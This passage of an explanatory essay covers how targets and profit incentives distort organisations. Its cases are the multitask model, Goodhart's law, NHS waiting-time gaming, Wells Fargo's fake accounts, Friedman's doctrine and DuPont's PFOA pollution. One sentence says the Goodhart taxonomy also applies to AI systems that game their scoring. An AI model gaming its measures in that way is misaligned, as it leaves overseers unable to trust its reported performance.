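| Bonus per hour | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value of teaching | Strain on teacher | Net value |
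|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 12 | 12 | $2,520 | $0 | $2,520 |
| $30 | 16 | 10 | $2,640 | $60 | $2,580 |
| $60 | 20 | 8 | $2,760 | $240 | $2,520 |
| $90 | 24 | 6 | $2,880 | $540 | $2,340 |

The best bonus is $30. In this example it always equals the value of a tested hour minus half the value of an untested hour, because the teacher gives up one untested hour for every two tested hours she adds. If the tasks did not compete, the school should pay the full $90.

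If an untested hour is worth $180 instead of $120, the best bonus is zero. A bonus of $30 would still bring four tested hours, worth $360, but the two lost untested hours would also be worth $360, and the teacher would be more tired. Above $180, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a fine for good results. The teacher could avoid the fine without any effort by letting scores slip, so the school should pay only a salary.

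Test scores also depend partly on luck, so a bonus tied to them makes the teacher's income uncertain. If she dislikes risk, the school must pay her more to accept it, which is another reason to keep the bonus small. In the example, the best bonus can fall to zero even without risk, which economists had long used to explain weak incentives.

### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker, such as a teacher, who cares only about her total hours and not about how she divides them. On a fixed salary, she will split her hours however the head asks. If the school pays even one dollar for test results, she will spend every hour on tested skills. So when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage.

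They prove this for a contractor remodelling a house, whose attention to detail the owner cannot measure. The proof holds even if the contractor does not mind risk. This result may explain why homeowners seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. Such bonuses are common in commercial building, where customers can specify and check the quality of the work.

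The result depends on people enjoying work up to a point and doing some of it without a bonus. This seems reasonable for teachers and nurses, but less so for a job that nobody would do without being paid for each piece. The result also describes an extreme case, since few teachers would stop teaching reasoning altogether for a dollar.

Employers have other ways to protect the unmeasured task. A factory that pays by the piece can inspect the pieces for quality. A school can assign tested skills to one teacher and untested skills to another, and pay a bonus only to the first. An employer can also restrict workers' other activities, which helps when they use the organisation for private ends. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect a firm to set stricter rules on personal business for a clerk on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, because the salesperson already loses money when she does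 personal business in working hours.

Incentives in the fast-food trade fit the model, although they do not rule out other explanations. Franchisees of McDonald's and Burger King paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects her restaurant lowers the value of her own business, so she can have a strong incentive to increase sales with little risk that she will let the restaurant run down.

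### Goal displacement and Goodhart's law

Sociologists described a similar drift long before economists modelled it. In 1940 Robert Merton wrote about goal displacement, in which officials come to treat a rule as an end in itself rather than as the means it was meant to be. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew on Richard Byrd's Antarctic expedition. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence in the United States that citizenship required.

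In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), Steven Kerr blamed whoever sets the rewards. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for research. Unlike Merton's officials, who had lost sight of what the rule was for, a professor at such a university may know that her students need her but still not give them the time, because doing so could hurt her chances of promotion.

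In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell each formulated a law about measures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording of both. Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, held that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. His law therefore predicts damage to the activity as well as to the measure. If pupils spend all year practising test questions, their scores reveal less about what they know, and they also get a worse education.

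### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide these failures into four kinds, which they intend to apply to public policy as well as to AI systems that game their scoring.

*Regressional* failure happens whenever a measure is imperfect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are usually not the best players. This happens without anyone cheating, and a coach can allow for it by expecting less of the tallest candidates than their height suggests.

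*Extremal* failure happens when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which it worked. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at nearly nine feet, needed leg braces to walk.

*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. If a teacher inflates her pupils' marks, the pupils have learned no more than before, and the marks no longer show who needs help.

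*Adversarial* failure happens when other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that Goodhart does not seem to have had regressional failure in mind, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use. The second objection matters more for organisations, because almost everything hospital managers and bank staff do in response to a target counts as adversarial if it goes wrong. The label does not distinguish altering a clock from cancelling an operation.

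A measure can also be unhelpful or even harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare, and choosing the highest scores does little harm. But if huge errors are more common than huge successes, higher scores among the top scores go with worse results. A manager who studies only the branches with the highest reported sales may then be looking at the ones with the most false sales.

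### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government published yearly star ratings for English trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other parts of the National Health Service (NHS). The ratings combined about 50 targets and gave the most weight to a few key ones. Managers whose trusts did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production targets.

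Reported waits in emergency departments fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours there, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming. Since 1996, the government had wanted ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards the star ratings, even the worst trust came close to 70%.

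Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had health services similar to England's, but they did not publish star ratings or tie performance to direct rewards or penalties. By March 2003, English trusts reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The share of patients on the list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

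Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that trusts counted as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to more than 50%. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Trusts also had to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency admission, and some met this target by moving trolleys into hallways and classing them as beds.

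In the worst case that Bevan and Hood report, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital's figures were not false, since the wait for a first appointment did fall.

How much the government knew is harder to establish, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Trusts supplied much of the data that officials used to judge them. Auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The National Audit Office separately found that nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Four of the nine had identified the problem themselves, but the other five cases came out only after pressure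 from outsiders. Bevan and Hood conclude that the government chose to ignore the problem. Ministers who had promised shorter waits had little reason to check whether the reported falls were real.

Patients' accounts suggest that the official figures overstated performance. In 2004–05 trusts reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey remembered being seen that quickly. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, though probably not often enough to account for the whole gap.

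Bevan and Hood say they cannot tell how much of the improvement was genuine, but others have been more confident. In 2010, Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland and concluded that the targets had shortened waits without apparent harm to less closely monitored care or to patients' health on leaving hospital. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the London School of Economics, had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked. Deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts also seems too little to explain why year-long waits disappeared across England but remained common elsewhere in the United Kingdom. The targets probably helped people waiting for planned treatment a great deal. But the star ratings were a poor guide to a hospital's overall quality. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

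### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo built its retail business on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. The aim was reasonable, since someone with a current account may well want a savings account at the same bank. The bank set sales goals for its branches and ranked staff against one another. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Executives often recognised that the goals were unattainable and expected only half the regions to meet them.

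Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes how some employees then opened accounts without the customer's consent. Others sold accounts to relatives, and one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24. The bank's consultants identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between 2011 and 2015, that customers may not have authorised. The bank's independent directors commissioned the report after a public scandal, so they had some reason to blame managers, but it also criticises the board and draws on internal emails and 100 interviews.

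A second measure can correct the first only if it is harder to fake. To measure quality as well as quantity, the bank tracked how many new accounts customers had "funded" by putting in more than a trivial sum, and later made this figure a condition of some bonuses. Some employees responded by moving a customer's money from an old account into a new one, or by briefly depositing their own. Others entered false telephone numbers so that the bank could not ask customers about the service.

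Wells Fargo also raised its sales goals each year based on past sales, including sales of accounts that nobody used, so branches had to open still more of them to show growth. Soviet managers knew this ratchet effect well. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise Soviet director would exceed the plan by 5%, but never by 25%, because next year's plan would start from this year's output. Wells Fargo's bankers were less able to hold back sales in this way, since many feared losing their jobs if they missed the current year's goal. Employees questioned about misconduct by the bank's investigators often blamed pressure to sell and only infrequently mentioned bonuses.

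People inside the bank had warned about this early. In August 2004 a manager in its investigations group reported that cases of sales "gaming" had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager wrote that staff felt they could not meet their goals without cheating, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior lawyer and others, but the directors found no evidence that it went higher. Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the retail bank, wrote in an email the same year that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

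As head of the retail bank, Tolstedt defended the sales goals. By 2012 regional managers were complaining that the goals led to useless accounts and misconduct. She told one of them to stop discussing this with the bank's chief risk officer. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned in 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1% of its retail staff each year for sales violations, he took it as a sign that the other 99% were honest. The board first heard in 2014 that sales practices were a significant risk. The board learned that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people only from legal settlements in September 2016. Regulators fined the bank $185 million that month, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017).

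The false accounts added little to the figure they were meant to raise, the number of products per customer. Wells Fargo reported about six. When consultants recalculated the figure without the unfunded accounts, the accounts with suspected fake funding, or the credit cards that customers might not have authorised, it fell by at most 0.04. The remaining accounts were not necessarily worthwhile, because a customer can put money into an account she doesn't need. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Matthew Raphaelson, the executive responsible for the sales goals, reportedly thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one.

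This was a failure of what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, because the useless accounts cost the bank money. Personal interests also contributed, since bankers were protecting their jobs and the executives who could have changed the goals had built their reputations on sales growth. The directors think Tolstedt withheld information mainly because she wanted to deal with the problem in her own way.

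### When policy and practice part

Wells Fargo had rules against all of this. It trained staff in sales ethics, ran a hotline for complaints and investigated suspicious sales. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt formal policies to satisfy outsiders while daily work carries on much as before. Sociologists call this gap between policy and practice decoupling.

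The bank's internal audits show how such a gap can last. In 2012 auditors examined the pay plans for branch staff and concluded that measures of customer service and sales quality balanced the emphasis on sales. They relied mainly on the plan documents and did not interview bankers to learn how the plans worked in practice. In 2013, the year that the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the fake funding, auditors rated the retail bank's culture "Strong". The dismissals also helped to preserve the gap, because each one enforced the written policy against an individual banker but left the sales goal in place for her replacement.

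Decoupling formal policy from practice does not always do harm. A hospital doctor who treats the sickest patient first, whatever the waiting-time target requires, also departs from formal policy, and most patients would be grateful. Patients should worry about the gap only if the policy would serve them better than the practice does.

### Whether organisations do better without targets

None of this shows that organisations would serve people better if nobody measured their work. Long waits had been a problem in the NHS for 40 years before the star ratings. In the 1990s the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had a very high death rate. The official inquiry did not find that its staff were bad people or did not care, and the hospital had not tried to hide the deaths, but good intentions were not enough to protect its patients.

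Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also measured waiting times, which is how we know that theirs were longer than England's, but they did so without England's publicity and penalties. This comparison suggests that attaching strong rewards to a measure can work when the thing it measures has gone badly wrong. The multitask model supports the same conclusion. When patients are waiting more than a year, shortening the wait is worth a great deal, and a strong incentive may be justified even if other work suffers. As waits get shorter, a further cut is worth less and the incentive should weaken.

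Wells Fargo faced no such shortage, as its existing customers did not urgently need second current accounts. The share of new accounts that customers funded recovered to above 95% by 2016. By then the bank had lowered its sales goals somewhat and was watching sales more closely, so the recovery does not show what either change would have done alone. The bank abandoned sales goals for retail staff after the settlements.

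Even when an organisation collects figures without rewarding anyone for them, people may behave differently once they know someone is watching the data. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statisticians later showed that monitoring deaths at each practice would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that this would have worked if he had known the threshold, because he seems to have stopped killing when he thought he was under suspicion. The monitoring could also have cast suspicion on many innocent doctors.

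Bevan and Hood would keep targets but make them harder to game. They suggest leaving some uncertainty about when and how inspectors will check, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on. They also want independent audits of the data and more inspectors who visit and talk to staff. Employees at Bristol were distressed by what was happening there, and a visitor might have learned of it sooner than a statistician. They do not expect these changes to end gaming. When they wrote, the government was planning to rely more on self-assessment and existing data, and less on visits.

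## When seeking profit conflicts with what people value

Wells Fargo's useless accounts cost its owners money, but some companies make their profit by harming other people. In those cases, critics argue that a company should pursue more than profit. The best-known reply is *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), a magazine essay in which the economist Milton Friedman argued that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits within "the rules of the game".

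### Friedman's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Only people can have responsibilities, so the "social responsibility" of a company must fall on the executives who run it.
2. An executive is the agent of the company's owners and should run it as they wish.
3. Owners generally want to make as much money as possible while conforming to the basic rules of society, which include both law and "ethical custom".
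4. An executive who gives up profit for a social cause is therefore spending other people's money. It comes from shareholders through lower returns, from customers through higher prices, or from employees through lower wages.
5. Taking people's money for public purposes and deciding how to spend it amounts to taxation, which is a job for governments that answer to voters.

Friedman concludes that executives should seek profit and leave social aims to governments and to individuals spending their own money. He accepts that some owners have aims other than getting rich. The founders of a hospital may want it to treat patients, and its manager then has a duty to them to pursue that aim. A sole proprietor can give up as much profit as she likes, because the money is hers.

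People who approve of the cause may underestimate the point about taxation. Suppose the manager of a bus company holds down fares to help fight inflation. Nobody elected her to do this, and she doesn't know from running buses whether it will work. Another manager would have as much right to spend the money on a cause that most passengers detest. Some reformers reply that politics is too slow for urgent problems. Friedman answers that they have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and now want to get their way anyway.

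He does not object to good works that pay for themselves, such as improving the town where a company recruits its staff. Barlett and Bubb (2023) describe a later form of this idea, "enlightened shareholder value", which holds that treating workers, customers and neighbours well can ultimately benefit shareholders. Where that is true, owners and the public want the same thing, so the dispute is about cases where companies profit from causing harm.

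In those cases, much depends on what the rules of the game are. Friedman never explains what ethical custom requires. In his example of an executive who spends too much on reducing pollution, the only limits he mentions are the company's interests and the law. By the end of the essay, he describes the rules only as "open and free competition without deception or fraud". Suppose a factory can lawfully release a chemical that its managers suspect is making the neighbours ill. If ethical custom forbids this, the managers must give up profit for the sake of people outside the company, and Friedman has conceded a good deal to his critics. If law and honesty are the only limits, his argument implies that the managers should release the chemical.

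### When profit serves everyone

Friedman also had an economic reason to trust the profit motive. He wrote that in an ideal free market, all cooperation is voluntary and everyone who takes part benefits. A bakery with competitors can make money only by selling bread that people value at more than it costs to bake.

In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu worked out when this reasoning holds for a whole economy. Every firm must be too small to influence prices. There must be a market for everything people care about, including clean air and goods to be delivered at some uncertain future date. Buyers and sellers must also know what they are trading. If firms then seek profit, the outcome is efficient, meaning no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The outcome may still be unfair, since people with little money may get very little. In *Companies Should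 Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales cite research showing that arguments like Friedman's depend on complete markets and perfect competition.

External costs break these conditions. Suppose a club would pay up to $400 to hire a bus for an outing, and the trip costs the bus company $300. At a price of $350, each side gains $50. If the fumes do $120 of harm to households along the route, the three parties together are $20 worse off, but the trip goes ahead because the households have no part in the deal. Friedman's complaint about taxation also applies, because the households bear this harm for other people's purposes without a vote.

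Market power does a different kind of damage, because it can make serving fewer people more profitable. For example, three people might be willing to pay up to $10, $6 and $4 for a ride that costs the company $3 per passenger. If several operators competed, the fare would fall to about $3 and all three people would travel. A company with no rivals makes the most money by charging $10 and carrying one passenger, for a profit of $7, compared with $6 if it charged $6 and carried two. The other two people stay at home, although each values the ride at more than it costs to provide. Market power can also divide shareholders. Hart and Zingales mention that a General Motors shareholder who is buying a car may prefer lower prices to higher profits.

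Buyers may willingly make a bad purchase because they lack information that the seller has. For example, passengers cannot see whether a transport company has checked its brakes. If it skips the checks, it can charge the same fare and keep the savings, and passengers will continue buying tickets they would refuse if they knew.

Friedman's rules deal with some of these conflicts, since they require competition and forbid fraud. He leaves external costs mainly to government, which can tax or limit the harm. This division of labour therefore works only if officials learn about a harm and act on it.

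### Shareholders who care about more than money

Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that executives should do what the owners want, but dispute his claim that owners want as much profit as possible. Shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for an electric car or free-range chicken. If a woman would spend $100 of her own money to prevent pollution that would do $120 of damage, she may well want a company she owns to do the same.

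Friedman would say that the company should make the money and let the shareholder spend it on clean air. Hart and Zingales agree when the good deed is separable from the business, as with a gift to charity, which shareholders can make themselves. But often it is not separable, and their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder could donate her dividends to a campaign for gun control, but it might be much cheaper for Walmart not to sell the magazines. Likewise, a shareholder cannot easily remove a chemical that a company has released into a river.

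They model the choice with a company that can be clean or dirty. Suppose it would earn $100 a share if clean and $150 if dirty, but the dirty method does $60 of damage per share to outsiders. Society is better off with the clean method, because the dirty one yields only $90 a share after subtracting the damage. A shareholder gives the damage a weight *w* between 0, if she does not care about it, and 1, if she cares about it as much as her own money. She votes for the clean method if 60*w* is greater than the $50 of profit she gives up, which requires *w* to be more than 5/6. Shareholders who care somewhat less will vote for the dirty method, even though the damage exceeds the extra profit.

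A company can turn dirty even if most of its shareholders would vote to keep it clean. Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for each share of the clean company, and says he will force out any remaining owners at $110 once he has a majority. A small shareholder reasons that her decision will almost certainly not affect the result. If the bid succeeds, she gets $120 instead of $110, and if it fails, she can buy her share back for $100. She sells, and so does everyone else. Nobody has the same incentive to clean up a dirty company, because the buyer would pay $150 for shares that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

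US courts and companies have since made such takeovers much harder. Hart and Zingales think that some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price. They propose letting shareholders vote on broad company policy, or choose funds that promise to vote in a certain way. If shareholders turn out to want only money, they will vote for companies to maximise profit, as Friedman recommended.

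Friedman's defenders can reply that governments should deal with external costs. Hart and Zingales are less confident in the political process, and they add that some standards, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation. They accept as legitimate the worry that managers who are allowed to appeal to ethics can use it to excuse decisions that suit themselves. This is a good reason to ask shareholders about particular policies instead of letting managers guess. Shareholders may also disagree so much that voting gives no coherent answer, as with the three groups in the bus town. Hart and Zingales admit that maximising market value could then be the best compromise.

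Another problem is that votes go with shares, so a rich investor has more say than a poor one, and a neighbour who owns no shares has none. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, a shareholder vote improves direct alignment, the fit between a company and its owners, but it improves social alignment only as far as the owners care about everyone else. Shareholders may also prefer not to be asked. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might call.

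### What US law requires of directors

American directors have a practical reason to put shareholders first. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* explains that state laws let shareholders elect the board and give the board the power to manage the company. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty, so they may not enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense. Lawyers disagree about whether directors must also maximise the long-run value of the shares. Hart and Zingales, in *The New Corporate Governance*, say that court decisions have sustained this aim despite its economic weaknesses.

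In practice directors have a good deal of freedom. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave most decisions to the board unless directors have enriched themselves or said openly that they are not maximising value. Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing, defended a fifty-fold increase in the price of the medicine Daraprim by saying that Delaware law required him to maximise returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could safely have refused on the grounds that the increase would damage the company's reputation, as it severely did.

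Directors must also set up a system to monitor whether the company obeys the law, and respond to the warnings it produces. According to Shapira and Zingales's *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), lawsuits over this duty used to fail almost automatically. Delaware's courts have recently become more willing to hear them, but in 2025 the state's legislature restricted shareholders' access to the company records these cases depend on.

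### DuPont and PFOA

From 1951 to 2013 DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. Its plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River, and the chemical reached the drinking water of about 70,000 people. In 2012 an independent panel of scientists linked PFOA to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. Shapira and Zingales reconstruct the company's decisions from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits.

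In the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA builds up in the body and does not break down in the environment. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in the young of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found PFOA in it.

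That May the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install equipment to burn the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted them to stop. They carried on, and the company later more than doubled production.

The documents do not show that anyone set out to harm people. A memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels was not a hazard, though the memo left out important findings. But executives avoided learning more. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

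In an earlier version of the paper, Shapira and Zingales (2017) considered three explanations for the decision to carry on. Executives might not have known about the risk, the pollution might have been worth its cost to society, or managers might have served themselves at the shareholders' expense. They rejected all three, and their reasons for rejecting the last two depend on how much preventing the harm would have cost.

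The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Future running costs count for less than costs due now, because a smaller sum invested today will grow to cover them. Shapira and Zingales discount them at 5.6% a year after inflation, which makes $1 million a year forever equivalent to almost $18 million today ($1 million divided by 0.056). They put the total cost at $18.8 million.

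They estimate the harm at $369 million or more in 1984 dollars. This counts only the six conditions among the people living nearest the plant, and leaves out environmental damage. An incinerator would have been worth buying even if it had prevented only 6% of this harm. It is less clear from these figures that DuPont should have given up PFOA altogether, since the profits from using it were worth about $1.1 billion.

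### When polluting pays

A company that cares only about its shareholders' money compares its gain from polluting with the penalty it expects. It will pollute if

*B* > *p*(*L* + *R*)

where *B* is the gain from polluting, *p* is the chance that someone detects the pollution and makes the company pay, *L* is the amount it would then pay in damages and fines, and *R* is the business it would lose through a damaged reputation. All the sums are in money at the time of the decision. The harm to other people appears nowhere in the formula, and affects the decision only if it raises *p*, *L* or *R*.

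DuPont gained $18.8 million by doing without an incinerator. By 2017 it had paid or committed about $1.1 billion in settlements, fines, research and medical monitoring. Shapira and Zingales discount these payments to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time, which reduces them to about $100 million. If *R* is zero, polluting was more profitable as long as *p* was below 18.8/100, or about 19%.

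Delay accounts for most of that reduction. At an interest rate *r*, a penalty *F* due in *t* years is worth *F*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. The table applies this formula to a single penalty of $1 billion.

| Delay before a $1 billion penalty | Value at the time of the decision, at 9.8% | Polluting pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | 1.9% |
| 13 years | $297 million | 6.3% |
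| 23 years | $116 million | 16% |
| 33 years | $46 million | 41% |

DuPont's threshold was lower than the 41% in the last row because the company settled some claims in 2005, well before the largest settlement in 2017. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if the payments had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of being caught was below 7.4%.

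The 19% threshold assumes that an incinerator would have saved DuPont the whole bill. But the plant had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years, and if the incinerator had cut the bill by only half, the threshold would have been 38%. Later penalties would lower the threshold only slightly, since another $1 billion paid in 2025 would have been worth about $22 million in 1984, bringing the threshold down to about 15%. The threshold also applies only to the choice between polluting and installing the incinerator. Even if DuPont had been certain to pay, penalties worth $100 million would not have persuaded a profit-seeking company to give up PFOA and the $1.1 billion in profits that came with it.

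Nobody knows how likely the executives thought they were to be caught. Shapira and Zingales think the chance was below 19%, because DuPont was caught only through a series of lucky events. A farming family whose cattle had died found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection. DuPont's staff had written candid emails before they understood that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to dangerous substances to claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which made the much larger settlement of 2017 possible. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

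That calculation probably understates the risk, since it covers only one route to exposure. Bilott learned of PFOA because 3M had announced that it would stop making the chemical, after one of its employees took concerns to the regulator. Another lawyer could have read the same announcement. The four events were also not fully independent, because a less persistent lawyer might have missed the emails and never paid for the study. Still, a chance of less than one in five seems a reasonable guess for an executive in 1984, when regulators knew very little about the chemicals in use. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties to companies that reported risks late, and received about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

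### Why lawsuits, regulators and reputation failed together

Lawsuits, regulation and reputation all failed at DuPont for decades because they all needed information that the company controlled. This shared need matters because people expect the three to make up for one another's known weaknesses. If a regulator is slow, victims can sue, and if the courts take years, customers can leave at once.

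People cannot sue over a chemical they have never heard of. DuPont held workshops to teach employees what not to write down about PFOA, and executives who received a memo on its effects in 1994 had to return their numbered copies for shredding. Even after the first lawsuits, the company took about 16 years to pay the largest settlement. Shapira and Zingales attribute part of this delay to delaying tactics, and note that companies can often keep other victims uninformed by paying more to those who settle in secret.

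Regulators had little power to investigate PFOA themselves. A 1976 federal law, which DuPont had helped to shape, presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. The EPA could not order tests of PFOA without evidence of a substantial risk, and DuPont held most of the evidence. The company also used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports harder to connect. DuPont had once set a safe limit of one part per billion in drinking water, but a team it appointed jointly with the state regulator raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. In 2005 the EPA penalised the company for failing to disclose information, in a settlement of $16.5 million.

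Reputation restrains a company only if someone discovers the harm, spreads the news, convinces people that it is true, and gives them a reason to stop dealing with the company. When victims came forward, local journalists would not cover the story. DuPont was the area's dominant employer and advertiser, and other churchgoers shunned the farmers who sued. By the time the national press took an interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that named the business executives responsible for the decision. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell, both of which cited his commitment to sustainability.

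Customers may not punish a polluter even when they know about the pollution. Shapira and Zingales cite research showing that companies lose little business after harming outsiders, compared with what they lose after cheating customers or investors. A polluter's customers may still get what they paid for, as people who bought Teflon pans did.

### How far one case generalises

The DuPont case shows that a large, respected company could profit from serious harm. One case cannot show how often this happens, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim it does. They chose DuPont because theories of deterrence imply that a company with a good reputation and plenty of money for safety is among the least likely to offend. If deterrence failed there, it should be even weaker elsewhere. But DuPont also had unusual advantages in avoiding detection and punishment, such as its influence over the local economy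 and its experience with regulators, so a smaller company might have found it harder to hide the harm.

The case is also known only because the secret came out. Similar cases that outsiders never discovered are missing from the record, but so are chemicals that companies tested and quietly abandoned. Specialists disagree about whether maximising profit creates significant external costs. In a survey of leading financial economists that Shapira and Zingales cite, 47% rejected the view that it does, and 30% accepted it.

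The mechanism is most likely to apply where harm appears slowly, affects scattered people and is hard to trace to its source. This is true of many industrial chemicals and some medicines, and researchers have found companies in several industries suppressing evidence in similar ways. It is not true of a bus crash, where the victims know at once who hurt them. A lower interest rate would also make distant penalties count for more. At 4% instead of 9.8%, a $1 billion penalty due in 33 years would be worth $274 million at the time of the decision, up from $46 million, though the running costs of an incinerator would also count for more.

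A different official aim would probably not have protected the neighbours' water. Friedman's doctrine does not clearly excuse DuPont, because hiding the test results is hard to reconcile with its ban on deception, and few people would accept that ethical custom allows a company to put a toxic chemical in their tap water. But Friedman relies on executives to keep to these limits even when breaking them is profitable, and most of DuPont's directors in 1984 belonged to a bonus plan that depended on earnings. A shareholder vote of the kind that Hart and Zingales favour would probably have failed too. Shapira and Zingales point out that DuPont had a large shareholder with a lot of money to lose, and that executives would have been unlikely to tell the other shareholders what they knew.

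They would focus instead on the terms in the formula. Larger fines raise *L*, but they also give a company more reason to hide evidence, and no company can pay more than it has. Rewarding employees who report pollution to the authorities would raise *p*. Courts could also charge realistic compound interest on damages from the time of the harm. If DuPont had expected to pay 9.8% interest a year, delaying payment for 33 years would have saved it nothing.

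## Whether competition favours organisations that ignore shared values

DuPont could easily have afforded an incinerator, but other companies might want to behave well and find that competition makes it too expensive. According to the selection argument, a company that ignores a value the public shares, such as clean air, saves money and can then take customers or investors from its rivals. Over time the more scrupulous companies copy it or close, so the survivors come to resemble the least scrupulous, whatever their leaders want. If the argument is right, replacing greedy managers with decent ones would achieve little.

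### Selection without bad intentions

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) compares markets with natural selection. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasons. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Before long, everyone still driving is on that road. Businesses can change in the same way. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that he has no plans to cut staff. Firms that happen to rely less on labour will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will end up relying less on labour.

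Alchian's reasoning applies however a firm keeps its costs down, although he was not writing about ethics. He also expected managers to copy whatever successful firms seemed to have in common, so a harmful practice could spread among managers who had never considered whether it hurt anyone.

In Alchian's theory, however, a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, and it has to do better only than its actual competitors. If every company in a trade treats its waste, they can all survive until one of them stops. Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the two players are level again. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So even if a ruthless company has lasted a century, we cannot infer that ruthlessness kept it alive.

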